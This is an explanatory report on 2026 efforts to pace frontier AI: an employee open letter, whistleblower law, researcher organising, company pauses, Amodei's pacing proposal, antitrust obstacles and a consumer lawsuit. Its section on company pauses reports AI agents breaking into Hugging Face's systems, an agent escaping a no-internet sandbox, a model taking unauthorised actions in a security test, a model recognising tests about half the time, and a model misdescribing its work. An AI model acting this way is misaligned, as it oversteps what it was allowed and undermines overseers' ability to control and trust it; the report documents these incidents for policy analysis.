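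In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Andrew Trask's comparison of the number of signatures with the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatories, evening of 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

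The Google figure is too high because the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the employee count covers only DeepMind. At all three companies, the share of researchers who signed could be higher than the table's figures, because the employee counts include sales staff and recruiters, though a few of them signed too. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, was conspicuously missing.

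The list had 1,224 names by the next day and 1,324 by early August, when Willison wrote about it. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) reported 1,386 on 6 October. The statement gained 190 signatures in about five days and only 62 in the next nine weeks, despite Coxon's resignation and calls from company leaders to pace AI development during those weeks. Most of the employees willing to sign had probably done so by early August.

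### How companies and the press responded

OpenAI replied that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Gold reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Endorsing the statement was easy for OpenAI and Anthropic because it required nothing of them. Axios reports that Anthropic had already called on 4 June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development.

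Some news reports misreported the statement as a call for an immediate slowdown. Gold's CNN article opens by claiming that top staff had urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, though its next paragraph quotes the actual request. In September, NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* still described the statement as an open letter calling for a slowdown. Nolan's article and Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) both explained that it did not call for a slowdown.

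The signatures don't show that more than 1,000 insiders thought AI was already developing too fast, though someone who saw only the CNN headline would think so. The mistake is easy to make because "pace" can sound like a polite word for "slow", and some signatories do want a slowdown. In a podcast interview on the day the statement came out, Altman also suggested that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to adapt.

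Politicians could also use the statement to support more than it asked for. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, described the request accurately but cited it in an argument for mandatory standards for developing frontier models. The statement doesn't mention mandatory standards.

### Wording that people who disagree could sign

Mowshowitz attributes the statement's broad support to its wording. It asks for preparation and leaves the decision to slow down for later. It uses "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", words that earlier campaigns had made divisive. It also warns of losing control of AI without mentioning human extinction, so people could sign without accepting the most extreme predictions.

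The comments show that this worked. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development, while Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't consider the current pace dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a carefully planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis.

The same vagueness limits what the signatures show. In an assurance game, a company needs to know how likely its rivals are to accept a particular limit. Thousands of employees could want tools for pacing AI development but disagree about every limit those tools might enforce. The statement makes it common knowledge that many insiders want the option to slow down, but not that they would use it.

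A narrower demand gives clearer information about its supporters. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. Diario TI notes that supporting one of these statements doesn't imply supporting the other.

### Earlier petitions and protests

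Employees had their clearest success at Google, where in 2018 many of them objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to use AI to analyse drone footage, and wanted the company to withdraw. They had leverage because Google needed their skills and cared about its reputation as an employer. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Google did not renew the contract in 2019. Google also adopted a ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, which it reversed in February 2025, as Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) notes.

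The staff protest deserves much of the credit for Google dropping the contract, since the company did so soon afterwards. But the Pentagon's project continued under Palantir, and the military later used Anthropic's AI through the same programme.

Similar protests failed in 2026. By late February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed a letter supporting limits on military AI. In April, hundreds of AI researchers at Google asked its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" despite objections from more than 600 employees.

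By then, Google had more to lose by refusing. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar contracts, so Google would have given up business that its competitors already had. The Pentagon had also responded to Anthropic's refusal by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's managers could reasonably fear the same treatment, whatever they thought of their employees' arguments.

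The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter made a more ambitious demand, a six-month pause. It relied on publicity and the reputations of its signatories, many of whom worked outside the companies and so could not withhold labour from them. No frontier company announced such a pause. The letter made the idea of a slowdown more familiar, but ChatGPT had already drawn much attention to AI, so it is hard to say how much of the later concern about AI the letter caused.

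In June 2024 a small group of mostly current and former OpenAI employees published the "right to warn" letter. According to the Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, the signatories called on companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who speak out. Their main leverage was their inside knowledge of the companies.

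The campaign group UltraViolet later complained in *AIWorkers Petition* that the signatories had won no public guarantees from their companies. Some of the signatories' demands have since become law in California. The letter may have helped, but the state's legislators were working on rules for frontier AI before it appeared.

### Whistleblowing and its legal protection

Whistleblower laws traditionally protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. As the 2024 letter argued, this leaves a gap for AI, because many of the risks that worry employees come from legal conduct. For example, a company can legally train a dangerously capable model.

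California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It protects certain employees who report that their company's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with authority to act. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously within the company.

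The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who designs training runs might not qualify. The law also doesn't protect people who take their concerns straight to the press, and a general complaint that the company is moving too fast probably isn't specific enough. An employee who finds that managers have hidden the results of a dangerous test has a much stronger claim to protection than one who thinks the next model should be delayed by a year.

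Legal protection also does little for someone who doesn't know how to use it. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that companies may check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because people agonising over whether to leak a document tend to reread it. Someone who complains internally and then leaks the same complaint is also easy to identify. The article recommends that employees contact Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers confidential legal advice, before they leak anything or resign.

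It adds that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 after accusing them of leaking information about experiments with a model design that may be harder to monitor. According to Astral Codex Ten, the accusations now appear to be false. If so, even people who haven't leaked anything have reason to worry when a leak comes from their part of the company.

### Refusing work and organising as employees

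Refusing a particular task is the most direct way to withhold help, and it works better when several employees refuse together. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activity", when two or more workers act together over their working conditions. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI researchers could use this protection without forming an official union. A company may not fire them merely for belonging to an informal group or planning demands together.

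Many safety demands also concern working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers or the number of people on a safety team. Demands about automating AI research could qualify too, since automation threatens the researchers' own jobs, but a strike purely to protect humanity might not. The act also excludes supervisors, so it probably doesn't cover many of the senior researchers who would have the most bargaining power.

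Organised employees could make a conditional commitment of the kind game theory recommends. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor because they fear Anthropic will build one first. OpenAI's researchers could refuse on condition that Anthropic's researchers also refuse. Neither company could then justify building the model by saying the other would. Astral Codex Ten suggests that such agreements would face less antitrust scrutiny than an agreement between the companies, but acknowledges that this example may be at the edge of what the law allows. Even if both groups refused, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build such a model.

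Organising at AI companies is at an early stage. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff supports interested employees, and Google DeepMind staff held a union vote after the Pentagon deal. Employees at Meta have teamed up with a British union, and one of them told Tech Policy Press that the group wanted to grow from hundreds of members to thousands. After staff objected to a programme that collects data from them, Meta let them pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time, a much smaller concession than delaying a model.

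Professional norms could make refusal easier by making it something colleagues expect rather than a personal choice. The best precedent is from biology. In 1974 several leading molecular biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied until the following year, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules. But public agencies funded most of that research, and few companies had money at stake. AI researchers would have to establish a similar norm inside companies whose value depends on building the next model.

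### Whether safety-minded researchers should leave

Some researchers have left frontier companies over safety or the uses of their work. NDTV's examples include Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind after its deal with the Pentagon. Leike now works at Anthropic, another frontier company. According to Fortune (2026), departing researchers had aimed most of their public criticism at OpenAI until Coxon resigned.

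In October 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged many more researchers to resign in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), which addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admits he once dismissed warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and suspects that researchers at frontier companies are doing the same. He grants they have information and resources that outsiders lack, but he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship.

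Bengio also rejects the argument that a careful company or country must build such AI first, because he believes none of them is ready to do so safely. He offers his readers an alternative in LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He therefore has an interest in recruiting the people he addresses, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He repeated the appeal in a November interview for CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

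One problem with the appeal is that it may draw mostly safety researchers, since people who put safety first are probably more common on safety teams than among the staff who make models more capable. If mostly safety researchers left, the companies might keep nearly the same speed with weaker precautions. The appeal makes more sense for someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining. For safety researchers, the case for leaving depends on whether their work mainly prevents harm or removes obstacles to the next release.

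In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026), who publishes Astral Codex Ten, argues that careful researchers should stay at AI companies. He criticises the view that people, companies and countries should unilaterally stop working on AI and raise awareness. He would prefer a global pause, but wants a backup plan in case it never happens. If the most careful companies are ahead, they could pause together for as long as their lead lasts and use that time to make advanced AI safe. He argues that careful researchers who quit now would reduce both the lead and the quality of the safety work.

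Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance of a global pause, which would give a 90% chance of a good outcome, and that the backup plan would give a 40% chance if there is no pause. The overall chance of a good outcome is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. If a wave of resignations cut the backup plan's chance to 30%, it would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to about 33% to break even. Someone who thinks the backup plan has almost no chance of working would need a much smaller increase in the chance of a pause to think the resignations worthwhile.

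Alexander's plan also requires a great deal of trust in the companies. Their leaders would have to stop while they were ahead, when they had the most to lose by stopping. Until then, staff would have to help them stay ahead, which adds to the race. Alexander's answer to Bengio is stronger if employees can make their company keep its promise.

Besides staying or simply leaving, a researcher can threaten to resign unless the company makes a particular change, or move to an organisation that checks what AI companies do. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move to METR. He thought that competition was pushing every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. At METR he could use what he knew about frontier AI without helping one company compete.

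### What gave researchers leverage

The table compares five of the petitions and protests.

| Action | What the signatories could withhold | Demand | Management's response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Skilled work at Google | End one contract | Gave way | Google's weapons ban, until 2025 |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Little, for those outside the companies | Stop the largest training runs for six months | No announced pause | The idea of a pause |
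| "Right to warn", 2024 | Little, for those who had already left | Specific protections for staff | No public guarantees at first | Similar protections in California law |
| Google military letter, 2026 | Skilled work at Google | Refuse classified military work | Signed the deal | A push to unionise at DeepMind |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Scarce skills at several companies | US support for developing tools | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Growing support for the option of pacing |

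Being hard to replace gives employees leverage only if their employer thinks they might stop working. Astral Codex Ten estimates that good AI researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each, so a company would want to negotiate if a dozen of the best threatened to leave. But signing a petition isn't a threat to leave, and *Pacing the Frontier* didn't include one. Employees who are easier to replace take a bigger risk when they protest. According to Obsolete, in 2024 Google fired 50 people who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government.

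A specific demand makes it easier to see whether it has been met. It was easy to check whether Google had renewed the Maven contract, whereas the US government could claim to "support an international effort" by funding one small research project. The pause letter was also specific, naming both a limit and a period, but it failed because it asked companies to give up something central to their business.

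When management agrees with employees, the result they want is more likely but harder to credit to them. In September, Amodei and other company leaders called for pacing AI development. Their staff's signatures on the statement might have been the reason. But Anthropic had wanted a way to pause since June, and Amodei cited OpenAI's July incident as one of his reasons, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The incident could have prompted both the signatures and the leaders' proposals.

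Concessions can also fade once press coverage ends. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar pattern at technology companies. Executives back a team that works on ethics or safety, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cut its funding. When employees protest, the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. A petition has no staff to follow up, whereas an employee organisation could keep asking whether and when the company had done what it promised.

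Researchers may not have this leverage for long. It depends on companies needing people to build their next models, and automated AI research would reduce that need. Astral Codex Ten says automation could begin to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, and urges them to organise before it does.

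## Case record: attempts by AI companies to agree on a slower pace

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI all spoke in favour of a slower pace in September 2026. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still asking for legislation to achieve it. Companies have paused some of their own training for weeks at a time, but none has measurably slowed its overall progress.

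### What companies did alone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, and stopped many smaller jobs until it had made their computing environments more secure. The company said this work caused significant costs and delays to its research.

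Besides the break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites as a reason early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

The slowdown was brief and partial. OpenAI announced it on 18 August. Ten days later it was training a model more powerful than Astra, and by early September it had released Astra. Rodriguez writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that, before the release, the researchers who tested Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because about half the time it recognised that it was being tested.

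Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI paused again in late September, after an agent in training got out of an environment that was meant to have no internet access. This time the company stopped all training with tools on its most capable models until it had fixed the flaw, and abandoned the model involved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that an employee acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically, and more than two hours passed before someone stopped it by hand.

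OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, as the Wall Street Journal reported and the company confirmed. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in describing the work it had done (Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product for safety reasons. But GPT-6.2 Astra was setting records by mid-November, so the cancellation seems to have delayed OpenAI by weeks rather than months.

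Companies have also loosened earlier promises. Anthropic pledged in 2023 to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but reportedly dropped the pledge in early 2026. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

### Amodei's proposal

The September debate began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it is helping to build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of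 dollars of damage.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

| Step | What companies would do | What governments would do |
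|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access like an employee's | Require every frontier company to do the same |
| Democratic coordination | Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Mediate, or waive antitrust rules |
| Global coordination | Keep to whatever limits governments agree | Negotiate with authoritarian governments, including China's, and verify compliance |

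A company can take only the first step without its rivals. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors banking regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

The second step could take several forms. Holland & Knight, a law firm, lists limits on the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software on its own at a certain rate would have to pass particular safety tests before its developer went further.

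For the third step, Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that he is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The United States could do both if the controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States, but Chinese leaders would then have less reason to trust the offer.

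By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The first three would mainly show regulators what companies are doing, and only the last two would directly limit speed.

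In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in June, Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that doubts its rivals will ever meet the conditions can still make such a promise sincerely, but it gives up very little by doing so.

Some people who want a slowdown think Amodei's plan is far too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably essential. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he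 would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it would take to make superintelligent AI safe, which nobody can reliably estimate.

### How rivals replied

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators too. He differed from Amodei about the law, writing the next day, 13 September, that OpenAI welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work (The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*).

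Musk replied "Dario is right", which did not commit SpaceXAI to anything specific. His support was not a complete surprise, since he had signed the 2023 pause letter.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded. According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, he said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that the details still needed work, and he connected it to his company's proposal for an industry-wide standards body. Such a body might set safety tests without limiting how fast anyone develops AI.

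Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster. He warned against leaving control to "a handful of entities" and wanted room for open-source models, which anyone can download.

Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg, had been speeding up. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with OpenAI's pause. A limit that left out Meta would appeal less to the other companies, because Meta could use the time to catch up.

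The four supporters therefore agreed on the general aim, and Altman and Amodei agreed on evaluators. None of their replies included a limit, a date or a penalty for breaking an agreement. Amodei had been vague about how much slower AI should develop, so his rivals did not yet have a precise offer to accept or refuse.

### The legal obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts have long read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints only. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, which means companies cannot defend them by explaining why they made them.

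Price fixing is the most familiar example of an agreement that courts condemn without weighing its benefits. Another is an agreement between competitors to restrict output, because customers get less choice and may have to pay more. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause fits this description exactly, since competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. A court that classed the pause as a plain output restriction would not consider whether it made anyone safer.

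Courts don't always treat output limits between competitors as illegal *per se*. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement, from a case about televised college football, that they ordinarily do. But in that case the Court weighed the justifications, because a sports league can't exist without some agreement between its members. It still ruled against the league. AI companies would have more trouble making this argument, since they can build models without cooperating.

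Even under the rule of reason, a safety argument might fail. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, and an industry could not overrule that judgement.

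Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of the people who would suffer it have no part in the transaction. But a company's lawyers have to consider the cost of testing that argument in court. Losing defendants pay three times the damage they caused, and consumers and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government decides not to.

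The risk also depends on how companies design a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers stop work on similar models until someone fixes the problem.

| Version | What companies commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pauses | Nothing, since each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
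| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| Formal agreement | Each promises the others that it will pause | Highest, and possibly illegal *per se* |

The law therefore discourages the solutions that game theorists recommend, because binding promises, inspections and penalties for cheating would help to prove in court that an agreement existed. Voluntary pauses carry the least legal risk but are also the least likely to last.

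The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies in a joint research venture some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge the venture under the rule of reason, and if its members notify the federal authorities, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. AI companies could probably use the act to study alignment together. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture, which is the whole purpose of a pacing agreement. Holland & Knight calls the existing protection "partial".

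Lawyers have proposed several ways round the problem:

- Companies could fund safety research together and each decide its own timetable. This carries little risk but doesn't ensure that anyone slows down.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. They have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Guidance would not stop a private lawsuit.
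- Congress could create a safe harbour, an exemption that lets competitors cooperate on stated safety matters without being liable for collusion.
- Congress could order developers to stop at specified levels of danger. Companies obeying a law are not conspiring, so Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but in June he saw no sign that Congress was about to act.

Amodei's embedded evaluators raise fewer difficulties because each company can invite them separately. But if METR worked inside every leading company and each one slowed down on its advice, the arrangement would begin to look like the shared auditor in the table.

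### The consumers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, making the subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

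The complaint relies on executives' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and that it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite the July employee statement (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, The Korea Times, 2026).

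The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" from the government as evidence that he knew the coordination was legally risky. They also argue that Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption shows that OpenAI went ahead regardless. Soon afterwards, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

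The plaintiffs claim that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, and they don't accuse the companies of inventing the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

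The case has at least two weak points. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and several companies can hold the same opinion without promising each other anything. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, but the companies may have been discussing safety standards rather than speed. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something. OpenAI's cancelled release might help them show this, but the company gave reasons specific to that model and had a better one within weeks.

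The court has not yet ruled on any of these claims. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the dispute to private arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported in mid-November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That decision does not address whether the companies made an illegal agreement. But the lawsuit may already discourage companies from talking to each other about pace, since anything their executives say in public could be used in the complaint.

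### Whether a pact would protect the leaders

A slowdown could also benefit the leading companies commercially. The technology investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives soon after the essay appeared. The FTC's chairman and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, have objected that a pact would protect incumbents.

Half a century ago, the economist George Stigler made a general version of this argument, that industries usually capture the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules to keep competitors out. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published before the September essay, applies the argument to Anthropic. It compares the company's safety proposals to an approval process designed by a drug maker and so expensive that no cheap generic could reach the market. It especially criticizes restrictions on open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's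 paid ones.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a dangerous race, and he wants regulation. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so Karpf doesn't think its chief executive should decide how fast everyone else may go.

According to a post defending Anthropic, archived by The Code, the company deliberately supports rules that burden the largest developers and spare small ones. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. It is less convincing about rivals such as Meta, which are behind in the race but large enough for the rules to apply.

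A pact's effect on competition depends on whether it caps AI ability or slows its growth. Suppose one company's AI scores 100 on some measure of ability, a rival's scores 80, and both gain 20 points a year. If they agree not to go above 110, the leader has to stop after six months and the rival catches up a year later. If they agree to gain only 10 points a year, the leader stays 20 points ahead, and its lead in time doubles from one year to two. Amodei's "limits on the rate" of progress sound more like the second arrangement, while the checkpoints that Holland & Knight describes are closer to the first.

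People who favour a pact reply that preventing a catastrophe is not collusion. An ordinary cartel makes money for its members at their customers' expense, whereas a safety pause would protect everyone, including people who never use AI. But one agreement can do both, and a court or the public can't easily tell how much each purpose motivated the companies. Felstead wants to make safety agreements possible, but he would give AI companies only a narrow exemption, with conditions that prevent them from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

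### What companies ask for and what they lobby for

If companies want governments to slow everyone down, their lobbying should show it. Anthropic's record fits its public position fairly well. It supported the California law, and Amodei now proposes a federal one with speed limits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also opposes broad pre-emption, in which a federal law would cancel the states' own rules. But Anthropic was ambivalent about SB 1047, an earlier and tougher California bill, and objected to its lower threshold for exempting companies.

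OpenAI's record is less consistent. Altman has promised to admit evaluators and says he would welcome federal requirements, but New York legislator Alex Bores accuses the company of lobbying against mandatory audits. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI accepts scrutiny only when it can choose the evaluators and end the arrangement. A company could also prefer one federal law to many state laws for reasons unrelated to safety. But an evaluator that a company can dismiss gives the company's rivals much less assurance than an auditor required by law.

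How companies conduct their own research is another test of their sincerity. On the day in September when OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry-wide slowdown, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person (Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The call required no sacrifice from OpenAI at the time, but that isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a company in an assurance game would keep racing until it trusted its rivals to stop.

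### Whether any company has slowed

The available measurements show no slowdown, though most of them could easily miss a small one.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A few days before METR published the estimate, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI. Some researchers at rival companies doubted METR's result, partly because Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't rule out a recent slowdown. METR's figure would be the same if Anthropic had been improving at three times the earlier speed in August and had slowed to twice the earlier speed by October.

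OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026. The company's August pause could not have affected that loss, because the pause applied to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Google DeepMind's internal index showed no sign of a slowdown.

The pauses must have caused some delay. OpenAI reported delays to its research, and the models concerned lost two weeks of reinforcement learning. But staff can prepare experiments, improve code or work on pretraining during a pause, and a company may make up the time afterwards. Even if the company recovered none of the time, delaying one model by two weeks would slow a year's progress by about 4%, which is too little for any of these measurements to detect.

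Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who took part in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, argues that nobody can measure the frontier well enough to pace it. Measuring a slowdown at one company may be easier, because it doesn't require a single scale for all of AI. The company could record its planned training runs, computing budget and release dates, and its embedded evaluators could later compare the plan with what happened. They would need to see the plan before the company promised to slow down. Otherwise, the company could announce an unrealistically fast timetable and take credit for missing it.

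## Case record: what governments have done, and what an agreement would have to verify

By early December 2026, neither American law nor any international agreement limited how fast companies could develop frontier AI. The White House had a voluntary accord with six companies, Congress was considering several bills, and the United States and China had agreed to talk. A binding slowdown would need a way to verify compliance, and researchers have only partly worked out how to do that.

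### The Trump administration's case against slowing down

The administration's main argument against a pause is that China would overtake the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the country couldn't pause because China wouldn't. "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," he added, according to Axios. President Trump describes AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no second place. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he has promised never to "stifle" the technology. He also sees the industry as an engine for the stock market, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026).

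Bessent's argument assumes that China would carry on, so it is a reason not to pause alone, but it doesn't count against a pause that China verifiably joins. Trump also says that the United States is "leading by a lot", and a country with a large lead could slow down somewhat and still be ahead. The administration's case is therefore strongest if leads in AI are short-lived or hard to measure.

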